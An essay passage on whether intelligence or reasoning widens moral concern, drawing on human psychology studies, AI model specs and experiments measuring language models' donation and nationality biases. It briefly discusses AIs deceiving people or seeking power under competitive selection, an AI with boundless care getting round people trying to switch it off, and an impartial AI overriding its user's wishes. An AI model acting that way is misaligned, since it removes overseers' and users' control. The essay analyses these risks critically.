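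People can place a rainforest in their inner circle of moral concern without moving anyone else out. To make people choose, one study by Waytz and colleagues (2019) gave them 100 points to divide among 16 categories, from immediate family to all things in existence. American liberals gave more points than conservatives to the distant categories and fewer to the close ones. Because the number of points was fixed, giving more to strangers meant giving less to family, so the result shows that the two groups have different priorities but not that either reasons better.

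Education is not consistently linked to equal treatment of strangers across the world. In the survey by Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, the link tended to reverse in poorer countries. If education widened concern by teaching people to reason, it should do so everywhere. Western universities may instead pass on values common among educated Westerners.

Studies of cognitive ability mostly measure prejudice, which is only part of how widely people's concern extends. Deary, Batty and Gale (2008) followed 7,070 British people born in 1970. Those who scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 had more anti-racist and socially liberal attitudes at 30, and their qualifications explained only part of the link. This is some of the best evidence for Singer's claim that reasoning widens concern, because the children took the tests 20 years before their attitudes were measured.

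However, the result depends on which groups researchers ask about. Brandt and Crawford (2016) used a representative sample of 5,914 Americans and a much wider range of groups. People with lower cognitive ability were more negative about groups seen as unconventional or liberal, and about groups whose members had little choice about belonging. People with higher ability were more negative about groups seen as conservative and conventional, such as Christian fundamentalists. Ability seems to affect whom people dislike as well as how much they dislike outsiders in general.

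Geoffrey Wodtke's *Are Smart People Less Racist?* (2016) tested whether attitudes translate into support for action. White Americans who did better on a vocabulary test expressed less prejudice against Black people and more support for racial equality in principle, but they were no more likely to support policies to reduce racial inequality. People can oppose a policy because they think it won't work, but the pattern is close to Singer's expectation that reasoning affects stated principles more than commitments that require sacrifice. The link between vocabulary and tolerance also emerged slowly, so ability may have helped people learn which views had become respectable.

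There is less evidence on whether skill with numbers widens concern. Dickert and colleagues (2011) found that changing the format of the statistics in a charity appeal affected donations from less numerate people more than those from numerate people. The greater consistency of numerate people doesn't show that they were more generous or helped a wider range of people.

Singer cites brain-imaging work by Joshua Greene on a dilemma in which pushing a stranger off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. Most people say it would be wrong to push. The minority who would push showed more activity in brain areas associated with deliberate thought, though critics have questioned the findings. At most, the findings link deliberation to judging by the number of lives saved. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2018) found that willingness to harm one person to save several is largely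 separate from impartial concern for others. Impartial concern was associated with empathy, and willingness to harm with psychopathic traits.

### Whether arguments change what people do

Professors of ethics reason about morality for a living, so if reasoning widens concern, theirs should be unusually wide. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists thought it was morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But the ethicists were not clearly less likely to have eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

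Teaching did a little better in an experiment by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020). They assigned 1,332 students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Campus restaurant receipts showed that the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Students could also watch a video, so the arguments may not explain the whole effect.

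Arguments can increase donations too. Lindauer and colleagues (2020), who included Singer and Slovic, gave some people a version of Singer's argument that failing to help distant children is like walking past a child drowning in a pond. The argument also explained how evolution could have produced a bias towards people nearby. It raised donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an emotional appeal with a picture of one child. Combining the two was not significantly better than using either alone. These results are more encouraging than the finding that doing calculations lowered gifts to an identified child. The difference may be that calculations don't give people a reason to help.

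More recently, *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared several routes to wider concern in three preregistered studies with 1,358 people in Britain and Kenya. Most of them talked with an AI chatbot that ran on a large language model. In the reflection condition, the chatbot asked people to explain their own views and values. In the empathy condition, it asked them to consider what refugees go through. A third version put them in the position of a refugee, for example leaving home or reaching a border, and asked what they thought and felt. A fourth answered their concerns with facts. The control group chatted about cats and dogs.

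The table shows the increase in support for helping refugees relative to the control group, in points on a 100-point scale. The last column comes from a separate British study, which compared the groups two weeks after the conversation.

| Type of conversation | Britain, straight afterwards | Kenya, straight afterwards | Britain, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection on own views | 2.9 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
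| Empathy | 3.6 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Playing the part of a refugee | 9.7 | 12.6 | 5.9 |
| Factual correction | 1.1 (not significant) | 6.9 | 2.2 |

Roleplay clearly had the largest effect in Britain. Facts had no measurable effect there, but in Kenya they seemed to help at least as much as reflection or empathy. With 250 Kenyans spread over six conditions, differences of a point or two between the conversations mean little. After two weeks, none of the effects was statistically significant. Some of the roleplay effect may still have lasted, because the follow-up study compared different people instead of tracking changes in the same people, which gave it less statistical power.

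Bashardoust and colleagues also gave some participants a flyer with facts and arguments about refugees. In both countries, only roleplay raised support significantly more than the flyer did. The roleplay lasted twelve rounds, twice as many as each of the other three conversations, but its effect on support largely remained when the researchers controlled for duration. General impressions of refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy they seem, didn't change in any condition.

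The results suggest that imagining another person's situation does more to widen concern than examining one's own opinions. They are a weaker test of Singer's argument, because the reflective chatbot supportively repeated people's views back to them and avoided counterarguments, so nobody had to explain why a refugee should count for less than a neighbour. Singer recommends imagining the lives of everyone a decision affects, so roleplay could be part of reasoning impartially as well as a source of feeling. The participants also only reported their attitudes and didn't have to give anything up.

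### People who do care widely

A few people go much further and give a kidney to someone they have never met. Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues (2017) found that these donors' generosity falls less steeply with social distance than that of comparable people. The donors knew the strangers were distant and still gave them more weight than the comparison group did.

Some evidence suggests that donors differ from other people in their emotional responses. Marsh and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 19 donors and 20 other people. The donors had a larger right amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. Brain-imaging studies this small often fail to replicate, so the result is tentative. The larger study of six kinds of extraordinary altruists, including kidney donors and heroic rescuers, found that they were also unusually humble and honest, and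 less likely than others to become distressed when faced with someone else's suffering. Sensitivity to other people's fear may lead people to help only if it doesn't overwhelm them.

Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022) compared the moral views of 61 donors with those of 58 demographically similar people. Donors agreed more with statements about helping others impartially, but were no more willing to harm one person for the greater good. Such comparisons can't rule out a role for reasoning, since donors may have thought hard about the decision, but they give no sign that donors are exceptionally good at reasoning.

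Giving a kidney to a stranger shows that the stranger has a high w, but it is little evidence about b, because the donor helps one person. Effective altruists are a better test of both. They try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, which usually means comparing how many people different charities help. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) identified two traits that predict interest in this approach. One is expansive altruism, a willingness to make sacrifices for others, including distant strangers. The other is a focus on effectiveness, even when this means ignoring causes that feel more appealing. Effective altruists score highly on both, but the two are only weakly related in the general population, so many people have one without the other.

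## Whether greater intelligence would make an AI care more widely

If reasoning ability does little to explain why some people care so widely, perhaps care comes before intelligence. Doctor and colleagues argue that care drives intelligence in cells, people and machines. Because their main argument runs from care to intelligence, it does not imply that a very intelligent AI will care about everyone.

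### Stress, care and intelligence

Doctor and colleagues define stress as the gap between a system's current state and its best state, care as concern to close such gaps, and intelligence as the capacity to find them and work towards closing them. These definitions don't require feelings. A program learning to recognise cats is under stress in this sense, because the distance between its answers and the correct ones drives its training.

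On this account, an agent becomes more intelligent as larger and more distant states become able to cause it stress. One way it can do this is to take on the stress of others. Sensors that monitored only the agent's own condition begin to monitor others too, and other beings' troubles become problems for the agent to solve. Solving them takes more understanding, which reveals more beings in trouble.

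The paper's best example is biological. Many cells in the body connect through gap junctions, channels that let molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. When an injury causes a spike of calcium in one cell, the calcium spreads without any sign of where it came from, so the neighbours respond as if they had been hurt themselves. Each cell is as selfish as before, but the self it serves now includes its neighbours. Together the cells can build a hand with the right number of fingers, something no single cell could represent. Cells that lose these connections may go back to looking after only themselves, which is how Doctor and colleagues understand cancer.

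People are not connected by gap junctions, the channels that pass signals directly between cells, so someone who hears about a stranger's pain knows it is the stranger's and can ignore it. A self can also grow and still exclude outsiders. The cells in a body cooperate closely, but its immune system attacks foreign cells.

### What an agent can care about and what it does care about

Doctor and colleagues use chess to show how an agent's care light cone, the states it can care about, can differ from its physical light cone, the states it can reach. A player may overlook a position that the rules allow because it lies too many moves ahead to calculate. A player who has lost the queen and both rooks may also still hope for a checkmate that needs them. A perfect player's care light cone would cover every possible board.

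A stronger chess player considers more positions, but even a perfect player, who considers every position, still wants only to win. Such a player takes account of what the opponent wants without caring whether the opponent gets it. An AI could likewise model the lives of eight billion people without caring about any of them.

Doctor and colleagues describe the care cone sometimes as the limit of what an agent can care about and sometimes as the states it does care about at a given time. If the cone is the limit, narrow human concern is no objection to the thesis, because people can adopt goals that cover the whole planet, even though they mostly don't. But the thesis then predicts nothing about how widely an intelligent AI will care in practice. If the cone is what an agent does care about, the thesis makes a prediction, and the human case counts heavily against it.

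Michael Levin, one of the paper's authors, seems to accept that human concern is limited. In a 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Michael Levin*), he says that a being able to care "in the linear range" about every living thing on Earth would not be a standard human. In the formula w × N^b, his claim means that people's b is far below 1.

Evidence from humans also weakens the argument that care leads to intelligence. If caring widely made people intelligent, those who give a kidney to a stranger should reason unusually well, but the studies of donors gave no sign of that. Care can motivate people to learn, as when the parents of a sick child study medicine, but ambition and fear can too.

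### The bodhisattva vow

In Buddhism, a bodhisattva vows to achieve awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. This awakening includes knowing all things, because helping everyone requires understanding everyone. Doctor and colleagues propose the vow as a design principle for AI. The vow extends a person's concern, which is finite even if they have plans for distant galaxies, to every being at every time. The paper illustrates this with a diagram of an ordinary physical cone inside a boundless field of care.

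Doctor and colleagues concede that a person who takes the vow will function much as before. The vow changes the person's goals, and any gain in ability has to come later, from years of effort. Their claim that limitless care translates into limitless intelligence mostly follows from their own definitions.

They compare the vow with three others. Someone who vows only to know everything has no drive to change anything, so they doubt that the pursuit of knowledge alone widens care. Someone who vows to subjugate everyone for their own pleasure has a vast goal, but one person's wants are few and predictable. Māra, the demon who tried to distract the Buddha on the eve of his awakening, vows, "Wherever there are beings, let me prevent their awakening!" He is a harder case because, like the bodhisattva, he is concerned with every being and wants nothing for himself.

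Doctor and colleagues reply that Māra only wants to preserve the status quo, which takes less intelligence than endless transformation. This isn't convincing, because if beings keep finding new paths to awakening, Māra has to understand each path as well as they do to block it. In any case, Māra's care light cone is as wide as the bodhisattva's. The cone includes every state that matters to an agent, whether the agent wants it to be good or bad for anyone. An AI with a large negative w for everybody and b = 1 would be even-handed and fully sensitive to numbers, but extremely hostile.

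### Intelligence with almost any goal

The example of Māra fits the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill helps an agent reach whatever goals it has, so an AI could use it to produce as many paper clips as possible.

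The thesis has a good deal in its favour. Chess programs overtook every human player without acquiring any goal beyond better positions. In the formula, intelligence helps an agent estimate N and find effective ways to help, but w and b are part of what the agent wants. However, some of people's insensitivity to numbers seems to come from difficulty judging whether a number is large, and a capable AI that already wanted to help might not have that difficulty.

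Bostrom's thesis is weakest as a prediction of what AI systems will want, because it is about which minds are possible, while developers build particular minds, by particular methods, from an enormous record of human thought. The thesis refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees wide concern, but it leaves open whether most intelligent AIs will care widely anyway.

### Minds without an evolutionary past

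A more hopeful argument is that an AI need not share human partiality, because it lacks the evolutionary history that produced that bias. People favour relatives, allies and those who can return favours because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Levin's *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* makes the part of this argument about humans. It blames "our innate firmware" for the readiness to divide others into in-group and out-group, and urges people to raise their compassion beyond it.

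Doctor and colleagues offer xenobots as an example of goals without an evolutionary past. These tiny organisms, which researchers build from frog skin cells, behave coherently even though natural selection never shaped them in that form. An AI is even further from the pressures that shaped people. It has no children to feed and doesn't depend on its neighbours after a bad harvest. If chimpanzees and bonobos treat outsiders so differently because of what they stand to gain or lose, a being with nothing at stake might have no reason to favour anyone.

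It might also have no reason to help anyone, because selection produced human concern as well as making it partial. Without that history, w could be zero for everybody, which would be impartial but would help no one. The argument identifies one cause of narrow concern that an AI would lack, but it doesn't give a reason to expect wide concern.

### Reasoning towards impartiality

Singer's escalator of reason could link intelligence to wider concern. If good reasoning leads to equal consideration of interests, and a more capable AI reasons better, it should reach that principle sooner than people do. It would also have fewer excuses for not following it. People who accept Singer's argument still have mortgages and children, and they get tired, but an AI could apply the principle in millions of decisions without losing interest.

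A Buddhist version of the argument may suit AI even better. According to the tradition that Doctor and colleagues draw on, someone who understands that there is no lasting self stops seeing one particular being as deserving special attention and comes to care about all beings. This is the only way they describe for understanding to lead to wider care. People may find it hard to believe that the self is an illusion, but the idea might seem less strange to an AI that runs as thousands of simultaneous copies.

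Both versions need a further premise linking understanding to caring. Singer now allows that people can have a reason to help without wanting to. The Buddhist version has a similar gap, because an agent that sees no difference between itself and others has grounds to treat everyone alike, but it could do that by caring equally little about everyone. A system indifferent to its own fate would not start caring about others because it treated their fate like its own.

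Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) are sympathetic to this route in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, but don't rely on it. They want AI to learn non-duality, the insight that the boundary between self and other is not fundamental. But they warn of "cold wisdom", in which someone grasps such an insight without becoming compassionate, and say the insight may not ensure benevolent motives. They therefore add care as a separate principle, which comes close to conceding Bostrom's point.

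Reasoning might also lead an AI to accept some partiality. Scheffler argues that valuing a friend means seeing special reasons to help them. His argument doesn't depend on a logical error, and an AI could find it persuasive.

### Limits that AI could learn or acquire

Large language models begin by learning to predict text, most of which people wrote. If newspapers give more space to ten deaths at home than to a thousand abroad, a model that predicts newspapers well must have learned that pattern. AI could therefore inherit human limits without the history that produced them. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research in which language models showed biases that mirrored those of people. They see some hope in this, because practices that make people less biased might also work on models.

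A model can learn to imitate biased writing without being biased itself, much as a novelist can write a convincing bigot. Its training text also includes writing in favor of wider concern, such as Singer's books and the Buddhist scriptures. Whether the model's own concern is narrow or wide depends heavily on instruction tuning, the further training that makes it follow instructions and behave as its developer intends. Finding out how much bias remains requires testing the finished model.

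Competition can also produce narrow concern. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, new systems inherit features from old ones, and some spread more than others. Companies and armed forces that fear falling behind will adopt the systems that win, even if those systems deceive people or seek power. He also doubts that the forces that made humans cooperative would protect people from AI. Kinship might lead AIs to favour other AIs, and, as in the Banker's Paradox, an AI has little reason to trade favours with people who have nothing it needs.

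Hendrycks's conclusion depends on which traits competition rewards. Breeders turned wolves into dogs devoted to people, and AI developers also choose which traits to keep. But customers can judge how well an AI serves them much more easily than how it affects anyone else. If Burum and colleagues are right that people reward the help they can see, the market may favour AI that is loyal to its customers over AI that is selfish or impartial. Such an AI's concern would also be narrow, but the narrowness would come from its customers.

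### What developers ask of their models

Developers can also try to decide how widely a model cares. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company made the change because models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

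Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that "care" means attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on, as a careful builder does. This is narrower than the Buddhist sense of care. The people affected may well be strangers, but the definition doesn't specify how much a stranger counts compared with the user, or whether a thousand strangers count for more than one.

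OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) similarly aimed to empower developers and users while preventing serious harm to them or others. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the new version drops a section on loving humanity. OpenAI presented the change as removing style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks it was a mistake because loving humanity is not a style.

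Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model, Claude. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people it talks to and the people its actions affect, and to give weight to the interests of nonhuman beings that matter morally. But Claude isn't meant to be impartial in everything it does. If it negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. Anthropic also asks it, for now, to treat not undermining human oversight as a higher priority than its broader ethical aims.

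These documents are good evidence of what the companies want, but weaker evidence of how their models actually behave. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Building in boundless care

Laukkonen and colleagues want much more than this. They want AI to have "boundless care", meaning unconditional care for the flourishing of all beings, without preference for any. They suggest three ways to achieve this: building such care into the system's basic design, writing it into a constitution, or rewarding it in the model's reasoning before it answers. One possible clause in the constitution would have the model treat others' suffering as a sign that the model is misaligned. They recognise that a model might comply with such a clause only superficially.

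Their mathematical version uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts and learns so as to minimise its free energy, roughly its surprise at what it observes. With v for the well-being of others (the paper uses w), the quantity to minimise is

F = ∫ q(s, v, u) ln [ q(s, v, u) / ( p(o | s, v, γ) p(s, v | u) p(u) ) ] ds dv du

Here s is the AI's own state, u is its possible plans and o is what it observes. The p terms are its model of how these variables are related, and q is its current best guess about s, v and u. F is low when the guess fits both the observations and the model. γ sets how much the AI trusts signs of other beings' distress, and Laukkonen and colleagues would set it high so that the AI can't easily discount them.

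That alone would not make an AI kind. If the AI's model predicts that others will be well, their suffering is surprising, and the AI can reduce the surprise by helping. But if the model predicts that they will suffer, the AI can keep F low without helping, because their suffering matches the prediction. A designer has to build in the expectation that others will flourish, and decide which beings v covers and how to add them up. The equation only expresses the designer's choice about w and b in mathematical form.

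In their wider proposal, Laukkonen and colleagues also want AI to treat all its goals and values as provisional, so that it never fixates on one regardless of the consequences. But an AI that did this could come to treat boundless care as provisional too.

The researchers have so far tested only prompts. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark designed to draw out harmful answers. The model received each request unchanged in the baseline condition and with added instructions in six others. These instructions were based on contemplative ideas, including boundless care, or on a combination of them. Another language model scored the answers for safety on seven criteria. Most of the added instructions led to significantly better scores than the baseline, and the combination did particularly well on requests involving self-harm, sexual exploitation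 and hate speech.

The result provides little evidence about how widely a model cares. A model can refuse to help someone write hate speech without giving any weight to a stranger on another continent, and the benchmark included no choices between helping few people and helping many. The baseline had no added instructions, so an ordinary request to think carefully about safety might have worked just as well. The scoring model may also have given higher scores to answers that sounded compassionate.

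On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Levin describes what might be a better test of what any system cares about. He would put barriers between the system and its supposed goal, and see how ingeniously it gets around them. For an AI that professes boundless care, this would measure its effort rather than its claims. Boundless care could also be dangerous, since the barriers might be people trying to switch the AI off.

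### Impartial or loyal

Suppose someone asks an AI to invest $1,000 of their savings. An AI that gave everyone's interests equal weight would probably notice that the money could do far more good for a family in extreme poverty. But giving the money away would be stealing, and the user would soon switch to another adviser if the AI pressed them to donate every time they asked about pensions.

OpenAI has a more principled reason for preferring loyalty. If it trained models to obey only instructions that served its own idea of the social good, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. According to the new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" also undermines human agency. An impartial AI could also be wrong about who counts. If it accepted the premises Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss, it might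 conclude that insects matter more than humanity and act on that conclusion.

Loyalty also has drawbacks. A loyal AI adopts the partiality of whoever it serves and helps them act on it more effectively. If most companies and households had one, those with the best systems would tend to get their way, and people without one would be at a disadvantage. So would animals and future generations, which can't instruct an AI.

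An AI can be weakly parochial without being strongly parochial, giving nearly all its help to its users while refusing to harm anyone else. This is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for, and it seems the better choice while nobody can reliably check what a model values. If developers get the details wrong, an AI that accepts oversight is easier to correct than one that is sure it knows what is best for everyone.

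A ban on serious harm may not stop an AI from helping thousands of users gain a little in ways that leave strangers worse off, because no single act is bad enough to refuse, even if the losses add up to more than the gains. But loyalty doesn't require the AI to hide those losses, and users who want to care more widely can ask it for help. If someone asks a loyal AI where $100 would do the most good, its answer should give every stranger's interests full weight.

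## How language models treat groups, victims and numbers

To give good advice about where $100 would help most, an AI must weigh strangers' interests sensibly. Researchers have begun to test how large language models do this, often with tasks that psychologists designed for people. The tests are easy to repeat, because a model can answer the same question thousands of times. But a model has no money of its own, so when it "gives" $3 it only writes a number.

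### One child against millions

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran ten experiments on 16 models from nine companies, with 51,955 usable answers. In the first experiment, Raiyan told each model that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. Some prompts told the story of Rokia or a similar child. Others gave figures for hunger in several African countries, adapted from the letter that Small and colleagues used with people.

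On average, the models gave $4.06 when shown the identified child and $3.79 when shown the statistics, a d of 0.223. This roughly matches the human effect in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, a correlation of 0.10, which is equivalent to a d of about 0.20. Raiyan describes the models' effect as about twice the human one, but that compares a d with a correlation. Raiyan also acknowledges that the human baseline is contested, because a large replication of the Rokia experiment found no effect. Some models may therefore show a bias that most people don't. They could have learned it from charity appeals, which often tell the story of a single child, or from textbooks that treat the effect as established.

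The average hides very large differences between models. A positive d in this table means that the model gave more to the identified child.

| Model | Average gift to the child | Average gift after statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
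| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

The d values need careful interpretation because a model often gives nearly the same answer every time, so even a tiny difference can produce a substantial d. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave the child only five cents less on average, but its d was −0.30. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a smaller instruction-tuned Llama always gave the full $5 allowed, so the test could not have revealed any preference in either model. Without these two models, the pooled effect rises to 0.265.

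Raiyan argues that instruction tuning strengthens the bias. The best evidence comes from Llama 3 70B, which is available both as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as an instruction-tuned model. The effect size, d, was 0.47 in the base model and 1.38 in the tuned one, but the gap in dollars between the two kinds of victim grew only from $0.86 to $0.99. Most of the rise in d occurred because the tuned model's answers varied less. The tuned model also gave the child the maximum amount every time, so the limit may have hidden a larger gap. Raiyan adds that the two versions may differ in other ways, such as the mix of training data.

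The results also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. With almost no randomness, GPT-5.2 favoured the identified child (0.44), but at a higher temperature it strongly favoured the statistical victims (−1.57). GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, shifted the other way, from −0.39 to 2.64. These reversals make it hard to regard either model's preference as a settled attitude towards victims. Across all the models, the effect was 0.24 at the low temperature and 0.10 at the higher one. More than three-quarters of the answers came from the higher setting, so the headline figure of 0.223 looks too high.

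### Reasoning about victims

In another experiment, Raiyan asked the models to think step by step before deciding. The ordinary instruction mentioned the situation, how many people the money could help and the most effective use of charitable dollars. Raiyan also tested an empathetic version, with questions about the victims' feelings and daily lives, and a utilitarian version, with questions about lives saved per dollar and how to maximise total welfare.

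| Instruction | Average gift to the child | Average gift after statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Empathetic reasoning | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian reasoning | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary reasoning made the bias worse, even though the instruction mentioned effectiveness. Raiyan suggests that a model builds on whatever it has already written, so one sympathetic sentence leads to another, but did not analyse the models' reasoning to check this. One extreme case inflates the pooled d, the tuned Llama 3 70B, which reached 6.37 because it gave the child $5 almost every time. But the average gap in dollars also more than doubled, from $0.17 to $0.42.

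The utilitarian instruction removed the gap, mainly by raising gifts to the anonymous victims, whereas people in the original experiments became more consistent by giving less to Rokia. The models' result only weakly supports the idea that reasoning leads to impartiality, because the instruction specified which standard to apply, but it does show that users can remove this bias with a sentence or two.

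Teaching the models about the bias increased it. When asked, they described the identifiable victim effect correctly about 94% of the time, but after reading a short lesson on it, they gave the child the same amount as before and the anonymous victims 18 cents less. Raiyan sees this as close to the human result, but people who were taught about the effect gave less to Rokia, the identified child, instead.

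The bias also remained when models compared the two causes directly. When they could split $5 between Rokia and a fund for the millions affected by the food crisis, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest.

### From one victim to three million

Raiyan also varied the number of hungry children from one to 3,000,000. The average gift was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for three million, a fall of 28%. In the formula w × N^b, these averages give a b of about −0.02. In the bird survey b was about 0.02, so in both cases the number of children or birds barely affected the amount.

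Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing, but it is closer to compassion fade, because the models were not valuing a fixed number of lives within a larger total. Some of the fall may have nothing to do with numbers, since the single child had a name and an age (Amara, aged 6) and the larger groups did not. Gifts were also limited to $5 and, as with people's donations, $5 may do as much good when a hundred children are hungry as when a million are. The number of victims explained only 6% of the variation in gifts, and some models, including Qwen3-235B, didn't respond to it at all.

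A further experiment varied both the number of sick children, one or eight, and whether they were identified. When every child had a name and a short life story, the models gave $3.60 for one and $3.59 for eight. Without identifying details, they gave $3.33 for one and $3.13 for eight. Identifying the children increased gifts to groups at least as much as gifts to individuals, contrary to what Kogut and Ritov reported in people. The models gave about as much for one child as for eight, which looks more like the large human replication, where offers stayed at about $3 whatever the number.

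More precise evidence about how models respond to size concerns money. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) asked ten models to rate, from −50 to +50, how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12. It then fitted a curve in which the rating grows as a power of the amount. When the nine instruction-tuned models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. At an exponent of 0.2, sixty times as much money multiplies the rating by about 2.3. At 0.01, it raises the rating by only 4%.

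Two of the models also rated all the amounts in a single prompt, and their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is almost proportional. When they could see only their own earlier ratings, their exponents fell between those for separate and joint rating. This resembles the evidence that people find a number hard to judge without something to compare it with. The tenth model, a base model, had an exponent of about 0.07 when it rated amounts separately. Models could therefore learn the flat response from human writing before any instruction tuning, although Marks and Vollberg treat this result as preliminary.

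The ratings also predicted the models' choices poorly. When offered a gamble or a sure amount, five of the nine tuned models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. So a model can rate £2 and £12 almost equally and still choose sensibly between them. The same exponents may not apply to lives, since the questions were about money that the model itself might win or lose. But the results suggest that asking a model to rate one disaster at a time is an unreliable way to measure its concern.

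### Lives in different countries

On average, Raiyan's models gave slightly more to an identified victim in a rich country than to one in a poor country. They gave $4.08 to a sick child in the United States and $3.80 to one in Mali (d = 0.30). Much of the gap came from GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the American and $2.76 to the Malian. For statistical victims, the gap between the two countries was only eight cents.

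A better-known study found the opposite order in GPT-4o. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, and from these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a score for how strongly the model prefers it. To compare lives, they varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a logarithmic curve:

U = c + a × ln(N)

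Here N is the number of lives, a measures how strongly the model responds to numbers, and c reflects how it values that nationality. The curves give exchange rates, meaning the number of lives in one country that the model treats as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* reports that Nigerians ranked first and Americans last, with one Nigerian life valued at roughly 20 American ones.

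The exchange rate of 20 can come from a mild preference if the model responds only weakly to numbers, just as a low b magnifies people's partiality. Suppose that saving ten times as many lives adds 1 point of utility, and that the model prefers a Nigerian to an American by 1.3 points. The exchange rate is then 10^1.3, or about 20. If ten times as many lives added 4 points, the same preference would give a rate of only about 2.

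The logarithmic curve also assumes that going from 10 lives to 100 matters as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The method is therefore better for showing how a model ranks groups than for measuring its sensitivity to scale. GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities also became much weaker when the question was worded differently. A model has no nationality, so a preference for Nigerians or Americans isn't in-group favouritism in the usual sense, and nobody has established what causes this uneven w.

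### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

A model that consistently ranks some lives above others might work harder to save the lives it ranks higher. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated the pairwise-choice method, using outcomes that included saving people of particular nationalities or religions, saving animals, and political policies. The estimated utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices, so the preferences were very consistent.

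The models then wrote essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked highly and one with an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome went with each.

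The judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman let the models reason first only on the essays, where it made no difference.

The models could do better or worse work depending on the prompt, and the judges could tell the difference. When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. They preferred it 61.2% of the time when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", and only 40.5% of the time when the prompt included an offer to fund something harmful.

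These results suggest that a model's ranking of lives doesn't motivate it the way a person's strongest concerns might. But the ranking could still cause harm if a hospital or charity asks a model which patient or project to choose, however little effort the model puts into its essays. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did affect their advice about donations.

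### Groups made from arbitrary labels

Minimal groups offer a cleaner test of favouritism because their labels mean nothing. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) built societies of eight agents, each a copy of a language model, and split each society into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one outsider. Each agent had a record of what it had given so far, what it had received and from whom, and which group everyone belonged to.

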